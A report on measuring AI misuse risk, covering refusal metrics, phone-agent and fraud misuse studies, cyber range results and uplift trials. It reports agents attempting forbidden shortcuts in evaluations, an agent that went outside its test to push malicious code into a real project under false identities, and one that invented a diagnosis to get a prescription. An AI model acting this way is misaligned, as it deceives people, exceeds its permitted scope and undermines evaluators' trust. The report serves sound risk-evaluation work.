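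Part of the jump may come from how the team counted refusals. GPT-4o also had a refusal rate of 0% in their baseline, although it had refused almost half the tasks in the original AgentHarm tests. Without a refusal tool, the team may have counted some refusals as non-refused runs with a score of zero, which would lower the earlier average.

Empty responses cause a similar problem. *FUSE* (2026), which grades text answers rather than agents' actions, multiplies the share of requests a model answers by the average severity of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 explicitly refused 3.5% of requests and returned nothing usable for another 19.5%. If the empty outputs count as refusals, it has the lowest harm score of the models tested, 58.27. If only explicit refusals count, its score is 73.02 and GPT-5.5 has the lowest, 66.27. An empty output gives an attacker nothing on that attempt. If a deliberate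 filter caused it, the next attempt will probably be blocked too, but a technical fault may not recur.

Newer agents can also look safe because they don't finish their tasks. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its instructions look harmless, so it measures accidental harm rather than misuse, but the scoring problem is the same. GPT-6.1-sol took a harmful action in 0.2% of runs at its high reasoning setting and 3.6% at its low one. But at the high setting, it hit the step limit in 94.7% of runs, often after cycling through the same few pages. *SEAM* therefore does not treat the lower rate as evidence that the high setting is safer.

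*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) sorts whole runs into five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, refusal of a permitted task, and unresolved because of a technical failure. In preliminary results for 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna had similar rates of unsafe completion (4% and 5%), but Claude wrongly refused permitted tasks more often (17% compared with 9%). An attack success rate would make the two models look nearly equal, even though legitimate users would notice the difference in refusals.

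### Refusing at the first step or during the task

Models tend to refuse less when they can act. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their agent tasks with similar requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the written-answer requests. The requests differed, so their wording could explain some of the gap.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave models the same AgentHarm requests in different settings. Refusal fell in all eight open-weight models when they moved from chat to tool use, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points, so a chat refusal rate is a poor estimate of an agent's. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. A system prompt that only described the model as an agent made little difference. Showing the model the tools lowered refusal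 even when it was instructed to reply in conversation. A judge model scored the chat replies, while a program looked for tool calls in the other conditions, so the sizes of the drops are less certain than their direction.

The point at which an agent refuses also matters. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing as a person would. The researchers defined misuse as a task whose outcome would break one of six laws and regulations. They wrote 144 tasks based on 34 official sources describing real violations, then expanded them to 1,381 variants across 27 commercial apps.

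The original tasks fall into six categories:

- Harassment and abuse (38.1%)
- False information (17.5%)
- Unfair competition, such as fake reviews (15.8%)
- Social polarisation (11.6%)
- Online fraud and scams (11.5%)
- Illegal or regulated activities, such as buying controlled goods (5.4%)

The social polarisation category includes flaunting wealth and arguing against marriage, which many people would not consider misuse. A refusal rate over the whole set therefore depends partly on whose rules the model should enforce.

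Sun and colleagues ran three tests. The first showed the agent a phone's home screen and one of the 1,381 instructions, and recorded only whether its first response was a refusal. The second compared the agent's choices with a recorded route through each of 144 tasks. The third let five agents carry out 50 tasks on a physical phone with real apps. A person checked every action and blocked the final harmful one, such as posting an abusive comment, but counted the task as completed if the agent attempted it. The requests were in plain language with no jailbreak.

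| Model | Refused at the first step (1,381 tasks) | Refused at any point on the phone (50 tasks) | Completed on the phone (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that testers need refusal rates for both the first step and the whole run. The first-step rate underestimates how often an agent eventually stops, and the whole-run rate doesn't show whether the agent recognised the harm in the instruction or only in something it met later. The two columns cover different numbers of tasks, so the gaps between them are not exact. Gemini's 14% is only seven refusals. But GPT-5.4's rise is too large to attribute to chance, given that the team drew the 50 tasks at random.

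An agent that refuses at the start gives the attacker nothing, but one that refuses just before sending may already have found the targets and written the messages, which the attacker can then send. Measuring a harm pathway therefore requires recording which stages the agent had finished when it refused, and neither the refusal column nor the task-completion column shows this.

Seed-2.0-Pro and GUI-Owl completed the same number of tasks, and each left 11 incomplete. Ten of Seed's incomplete runs were refusals, whereas GUI-Owl never refused and failed all 11 for other reasons. Better navigation would probably make GUI-Owl more dangerous but would change Seed's result much less.

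Testing against recorded routes took fewer resources than testing on the phone, but it measured refusal more reliably than completion. On the 50 shared tasks, the two methods agreed about refusal in 224 of 250 runs (89.6%) but about the full outcome (completed, refused or otherwise failed) in only 109. In 113 of the other 141 runs, the agent succeeded on the phone but failed the recorded test, probably because it took a valid route that differed from the recording. A test that permits only one route has the same flaw as a kill chain that leaves out the attacker's alternatives.

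In the recorded test, almost every agent had its highest completion rate on fraud tasks, and Gemini completed 52.0% of them. Gemini refused 1.4% of fraud tasks at the first step, compared with 7.2% of harassment tasks. Many fraud tasks use actions that are easy to perform and look innocent, such as sending a message or posting contact details. Unfair competition tasks were harder for most agents because they often involved working through several menus.

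The models refused few harmful tasks even though they could recognize most of them as harmful. When Sun and colleagues asked whether the tasks were harmful, GUI-Owl correctly identified 68.8% of the harmful ones and Qwen3.5-Plus 93.1%. As agents, they refused 0% and 2.2% at the first step. A small separate model that read only the instruction sorted harmful from harmless tasks with 94.4% accuracy. The best classifier in *AgentHazard* caught 27% of cases, but those cases spread the harm over steps that each looked like ordinary work.

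### How much harm a compliant agent does

In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line. They turned US court opinions into 836 tasks that describe in neutral language what convicted people had done, and used 300 of them for direct requests. When they checked 30 tasks by hand, four no longer described anything explicitly illegal, so compliance was not always a clear failure.

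Song and Qi had one judge rate how much the agent helped with the task and another rate how large a harm its output could enable, then averaged the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The large open-weight models refused 55–72% of direct requests and scored 51–58 on average on the runs they did not refuse. Two smaller models refused only 16–39% but scored 38–44 on average.

Multiplying each group's compliance rate by its score gives a range of about 14–26 for the large models and 23–37 for the small ones. By that measure, the small models are generally worse. An attacker who can repeat a refused request might still prefer a large model, because it scores higher when it complies. When a simulated user persisted, all eight models that Song and Qi tested eventually complied, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had refused every direct request.

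The ratings are weaker evidence than AgentHarm's checklists. A language model made up the results of the agent's tool calls, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did all the judging. It mislabelled two GPT-5.2 runs as refusals because the agent had described harmful work in safety terms. The rating for the scale of harm is also a model's estimate of what someone could do with the output, which nobody tried to use. The refusal rates are more reliable, and they are enough to show that frequent refusals and limited harm do not always go together.

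### Help with each stage of a fraud

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to a harm pathway with text models. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, covered three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. For each, they imagined a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. They divided every crime into six stages:

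1. Planning and preparation
2. Gathering information about targets
3. Creating false identities or documents
4. Contacting and deceiving the victim
5. Avoiding detection
6. Reaching more victims

The researchers gave the model two fixed prompts at each stage and kept the earlier conversation in context. This produced 1,674 sequences and 20,088 evaluations across 14 models and their settings. Law-enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write two six-level rubrics. The first, actionability, measures whether a response is ready to use in a crime, and the second, information access, measures whether it goes beyond what experts think a web search would provide.

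On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored one or two, which means they refused or gave generic information. Another 5.6% scored four or more, which means the material was ready to use. On information access, 67.5% scored low and 7.5% scored four or more. Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests raised compliance, but the level of assistance stayed low.

The headline figure of 88.5% combines refusals with unhelpful answers, so it can't show which of the two kept the scores down. The comparison between models is more informative. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, retrained to remove its refusals, had the highest predicted actionability score, ahead of much larger models. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk. The results are consistent with this, but the study didn't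 include uncensored versions of the strongest models, so it didn't measure how much those models could help if they stopped refusing.

UK AISI also says that 5 to 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and that almost all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The figures in the full paper suggest that other models produced a larger share. The two uncensored models scored four or more for actionability on 22.5% of their responses and for information access on 10.7%. If all 14 models had supplied equal numbers of responses, these two would account for about 57% of the high actionability scores and 20% of the high information-access scores. Their true shares are probably smaller, because the researchers tested several other models at more than one reasoning setting.

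Like SciHazard's averages, these percentages don't show whether the same model helped at every stage. One good answer could be enough for a criminal who already has a list of targets, but a beginner may need usable help at all six stages. The share of sequences with usable help at all six would better measure the risk from beginners.

Mai and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge after comparing its scores with experts' scores. Its agreement with the experts on actionability was 0.721, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.847 between the experts. Because only one response in 18 scored four or more, a modest number of judging errors could change that share noticeably. A real criminal could get more help than these figures suggest, because the prompts never adapted to the model's replies and the study left out images, audio and video, which feature in much reported AI fraud.

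### Victims and people without AI

AgentHarm's simulated tools leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face. A search finds a supplier, and an email reaches its recipient without being blocked by a spam filter or questioned by a suspicious reader. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the tasks proxies for harm and note that they are easier than real ones. For computer intrusions, testers can use cyber ranges, where an attack has to work against a functioning network.

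The phone study used real apps, so an agent could run into real safeguards. In a separate demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a diagnosis to get a prescription from an online doctor, then paid for a product that required one. This is a single case, but a refusal test could not have shown that the pharmacy's check would fail. In the 50 scored tasks, human reviewers blocked the last harmful action, so those tasks could not show whether the apps would have removed a post or suspended an account afterwards.

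Fraud also succeeds only if the victim believes it. The AISI study graded material that no target saw, and the phone study counted a scam message as a success once the agent tried to send it. Tests with real recipients are possible. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), for example, compared how well an AI agent and a human operator won the trust of people who did not expect to be talking to an AI.

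AgentHarm, ANCHOR and the AISI study do not measure uplift, because they include no comparison with attackers who work without AI. Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find. Sun and colleagues timed themselves on the 50 phone tasks and took 78 seconds on average, compared with 58 for GUI-Owl and 320 for Gemini across their tests. Since the researchers could do the tasks by hand, the agents mainly contributed labour rather than skill. Even a slow agent could increase expected harm by letting one person run many attempts at once.

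## Tests in which an AI agent must finish a whole chain of steps

In a cyber range, the agent attacks working computers instead of calling simulated tools. If it fails to get a password from one machine, it has to attack the next without it. AISI, which also ran the fraud study, has published range results since March 2026. Many of the same models were also tested on isolated hacking tasks, so their performance can be measured by score on isolated tasks, average number of range steps completed, or end-to-end completion.

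### From isolated puzzles to whole networks

The usual isolated test is a capture-the-flag task. The agent looks for a weakness in a small system and uses it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Each task tests a skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI has 96 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) equates the hardest level with ten or more years of experience. An agent that fails one task can still score full marks on the next.

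A range links such skills together. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent explores the network, steals login credentials, moves from machine to machine and reverse-engineers unfamiliar programs. It often needs what it gains at one step to complete a later one. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

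A long chain magnifies small differences in reliability. If an agent had one try at each of 32 steps and succeeded at each with the same independent probability p, it would complete the range with probability p³².

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

An improvement of about two percentage points per step, which a test of a single step could easily miss, would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Real runs don't follow this calculation exactly, because agents can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others.

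### The first complete runs

Folkerts and colleagues at AISI reported the first results in March 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With each run capped at 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the cap to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. The best single run reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

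In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers. When an agent fails early in a chain, the test can't measure its ability at later stages unless the testers also start some runs further along.

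By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a completion rate precisely. Two models with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more completions roughly a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. A model that scores zero may still be able to finish, since one with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten 35% of the time.

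In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone would soon be able to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. By then, four closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

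### Three readings of the same progress

These are the main results that a decision-maker could have read at each point, for the strongest models AISI had reported on.

| Date | Isolated tasks | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Not part of the range study | 9.8 of 32 with 10 million tokens | None |
| April 2026 | 73% at expert level | 22 of 32 with 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
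| May 2026 | Close to 100% on the longest tasks | Shown only as a curve | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Too easy to rank the strongest models | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The average number of steps completed was the earliest warning sign on this range. It rose nearly sixfold between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, while the number of complete runs stayed at zero. Someone who tracked only complete runs would have seen no change over eighteen months of model releases and then, a few weeks later, a model that could carry out the whole attack.

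However, the steps aren't equally difficult. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that the whole attack would take a human expert 14 hours, and that the run that reached step 22 had done about 6 hours of that work. It had completed 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work. The other ten steps would take an expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each of the first 22. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours, so the 43% figure is approximate too.

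An average can also be unlike most individual runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs in April account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed over ten attempts. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from the three complete runs.

Kimi K3 shows the same effect. Without its one complete run, its average falls from 17 steps to about 15. It resembled Opus 4.6, then five months old, by average steps, but it was also one of the few models that could finish the range. A defender can use the average to estimate how a typical run would go, but an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finishing the range and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one complete run.

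That calculation assumes the attacker can keep trying, which is true in a range that resets after every run. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. Repetition also won't help if the model always fails at the same step because it lacks the necessary skill. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run and still not get past the step where DeepSeek fails.

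Scores on isolated tasks were less informative in April. Mythos Preview passed more than 85% of the tasks at the second-easiest level, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 had similar scores across several levels. A decision-maker who saw only those scores could have concluded that Mythos Preview was about as capable as other leading models.

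Isolated tasks did show the general trend. AISI measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February, it estimated that the length of isolated task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. But by May, the new Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell at what length its reliability would begin to fall.

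The choice of test can also change the answer to a practical question AISI wanted to settle: how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models. Defenders can use that delay to prepare before similar abilities become available without the developer's safeguards. On isolated tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models in cybersecurity even when it came out.

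A planner who relied on isolated tasks would have assumed a shorter delay, which is the safer mistake. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks. AISI also can't tell from the step counts why GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Testing that step in isolation would help separate these explanations, because a model that passes it alone but fails it in the range probably has trouble with the length of the task.

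Isolated tests can also measure skills that a range doesn't require. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 still completed the range The Last Ones, so that range doesn't require this level of skill. An attack on a real company that used only well-maintained software might require it at the first step.

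### A harder network without a planted route

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately built a route into it. AISI removed this help from its next ranges and added defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) gives the results for the hardest of these ranges.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network have separate login systems. The network also has a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened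 cyber range*, reports that the models received only this objective.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

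The firm Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other tasks, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lets readers compare the two models on several kinds of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
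| Challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | No successful runs | 11 of 11 finished runs |

On isolated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra seems slightly better than a model that was already nearly perfect. It succeeded more than twice as often as that model on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and it always succeeded on Zero Energy, where the other model never did. The two organisations used different set-ups, so these gains aren't strictly comparable in size. But the pattern fits the arithmetic of long chains, in which a small gain at each stage can greatly increase how often the whole chain is completed.

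In the isolated tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, and failed those tasks about half the time. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has human defenders who respond to an alert. If avoiding detection is a bottleneck in well-monitored companies, the completion rates on these ranges overstate how much the new model would help an attacker there.

AISI also had little warning that an agent would complete Zero Energy. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", in a post that Constantin quotes. Gradual progress on The Last Ones had been visible because its designers could count steps along the route they had planted. Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic but makes partial progress harder to score. Testers could still record milestones, such as the first stolen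 password or the first machine under the agent's control, but different runs might reach the goal through different ones.

Waiting for this result would also have meant acting late. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the company's upcoming Astra model. AISI published the Zero Energy results almost four months later and said they supported OpenAI's classification.

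### Defenders, starting access and token budgets

A complete run shows that an agent can get through the test from start to finish. Whether that amounts to a harm pathway depends on what the testers left out at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

Runs of The Last Ones begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so much of the delivery and initial exploitation in the seven-stage kill chain is already over. AISI meant Zero Energy to start the agent further out, but a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz lists this among the caveats from AISI's technical report. The completion rate of 12 out of 12 therefore applies to a shorter chain than the one AISI had designed. It is still evidence about real networks, which also contain mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the models would have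 got through the outer layer.

The chain also leaves out the final stages of an attack. Administrative control of the research systems lets an attacker steal or destroy data, but the agents didn't have to do either, and they didn't have to find a buyer or collect a ransom. The damage depends on those later stages and on whether the company can detect the attack and recover. Anyone estimating harm from range results has to use other evidence for these stages.

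The lack of defenders matters most for The Last Ones, which has no active defenders or defensive software and does not penalize an agent for setting off an alert. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate what that protection found. A median run of 15.4 hours would give such a team time to act, though a five-hour run overnight might not.

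AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections that didn't work well inside a simulated network, including one that guards stored login credentials. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Zorz reports that AISI itself said most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and security. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but the lack of real users and old equipment may have made it harder, because users can be tricked and old equipment often has known flaws.

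The word "hardened" seems to mean different things in different tests. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products but solved none of the challenges in the hardest group. Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, but GPT-6 Astra got through it in every finished run. These findings don't contradict each other, because each group designed its own targets.

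The token budget can change the result as much as the choice of model. Folkerts and colleagues found that performance on The Last Ones rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have made it look much weaker.

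AISI caps its isolated tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years and to stop the newest models from passing almost everything, but it acknowledges that the cap understates what these models can do. A fixed budget is suitable for tracking a trend. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, testers should match the budget to that attacker, as they should with the number of attempts in a jailbreak test. The longest runs of Opus 4.6 cost $85, which would deter few criminals.

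Tests eventually become too easy to separate the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models now master within months. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Once completion reaches 100%, time and cost can still separate models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same completion rate on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra cost about two-fifths as much, so an attacker with a fixed budget could use it to attack about two and a half times as many companies.

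### Prohibited shortcuts

An agent can also reach the goal in a way the test was never meant to allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. A monitoring model searched the full record of each run in AISI's cyber tests for such actions. Every model AISI examined had attempted some. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the test software for the answer.

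The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to attempt shortcuts. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

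These are rates of attempted cheating, and a failed attempt doesn't raise a model's score. AISI says that its staff read the records of all its published capability tests by hand and, to the best of their knowledge, no model cheated successfully in the results it reports. The completion rates for the ranges are therefore probably not inflated by cheating, though the staff could have missed a clever shortcut. A team that checked only whether the agent produced the right flag could not tell whether it had cheated to get it.

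Shortcuts affect a pathway estimate in different ways. An agent that gets the answer from the scoring software has shown nothing about its ability to attack a company, because a company has no scoring software. An agent that attacks a machine outside the permitted area may have found a route that a criminal, who isn't bound by the test's rules, would use. A range that forbids attacks through suppliers or employees leaves those branches out of the attack graph, and testers who discard every run with a violation would lose evidence of such routes.

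A week after AISI published its findings on cheating, its security team discovered that agents had acted outside the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve an existing range and a new one. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in a single sustained effort. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

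The incident is poor evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. AISI had misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going outside the intended scope, although it also did this in some runs with correct instructions. The incident does show what the ranges leave out, since the agent's plan failed at a stage that depended on a human, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has such a stage.

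AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it was resuming most of its work with live monitoring of runs and tighter limits on internet access. These changes make the tests safer but may make scores harder to compare over time. An agent might do worse just because it can't download a tool that an earlier model could.

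### Ability without refusal

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison also ran without theirs. This is deliberate, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The completion rates therefore don't measure how often the models would refuse, or the chance that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company. That person would first have to get the model to cooperate and then keep it working for hours without the provider noticing. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Range runs with these safeguards switched on would measure their effect on the whole attack, which neither a refusal rate nor a range run without safeguards can do.

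For open-weight models, the gap between the test and ordinary use is smaller. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused isolated tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its refusal training and run it where no provider can monitor its use. The model's completion rate on a range is then close to what an attacker could get on a similar network.

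### A simulated laboratory

Tests of long chains are beginning to appear in biology as well. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out without human direction. The workflow was equivalent to several weeks of work with harmless organisms. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and says that it does not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift". The share of the workflow completed can't establish that threshold without a human comparison. The simulation also assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, which most attackers would find hard to get access to.

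## Experiments with human participants

To measure how much an AI system helps people, researchers have to observe people attempting a task with and without it. In an uplift study, they recruit volunteers and randomly choose which of them get the AI system. The others get what they would otherwise have used, usually ordinary internet access. People who choose to use AI may already be more motivated or skilled than people who don't. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so researchers can attribute a large enough gap between the groups to the AI.

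The researchers also choose and register in advance the outcome that will settle the question. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report the most striking one. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if the AI makes no difference.

A common way to express the result is the risk ratio:

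risk ratio = share of the AI group that succeeds / share of the control group that succeeds

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the AI group succeeded twice as often. Researchers report the ratio with an interval of values reasonably compatible with the data, which is wider when the groups are small.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials under five principles. Four of the principles concern ways a trial can mislead: its outcome may not measure the ability that matters, something other than AI may explain the difference between groups, the result may not apply to other people or models, or there may be too little data. The fifth principle is that other researchers should be able to check the work.

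### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that providers use to block dangerous requests. Like AISI's range tests, the trial therefore measured what the models could contribute when providers did not block requests.

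The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before random assignment. They then worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* modelled how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that is safer to study. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The paper also gives the success rate for each task.

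| Outcome | AI group | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed the core workflow. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

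Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from the control group's 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect its designers expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

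### No significant effect, but some progress

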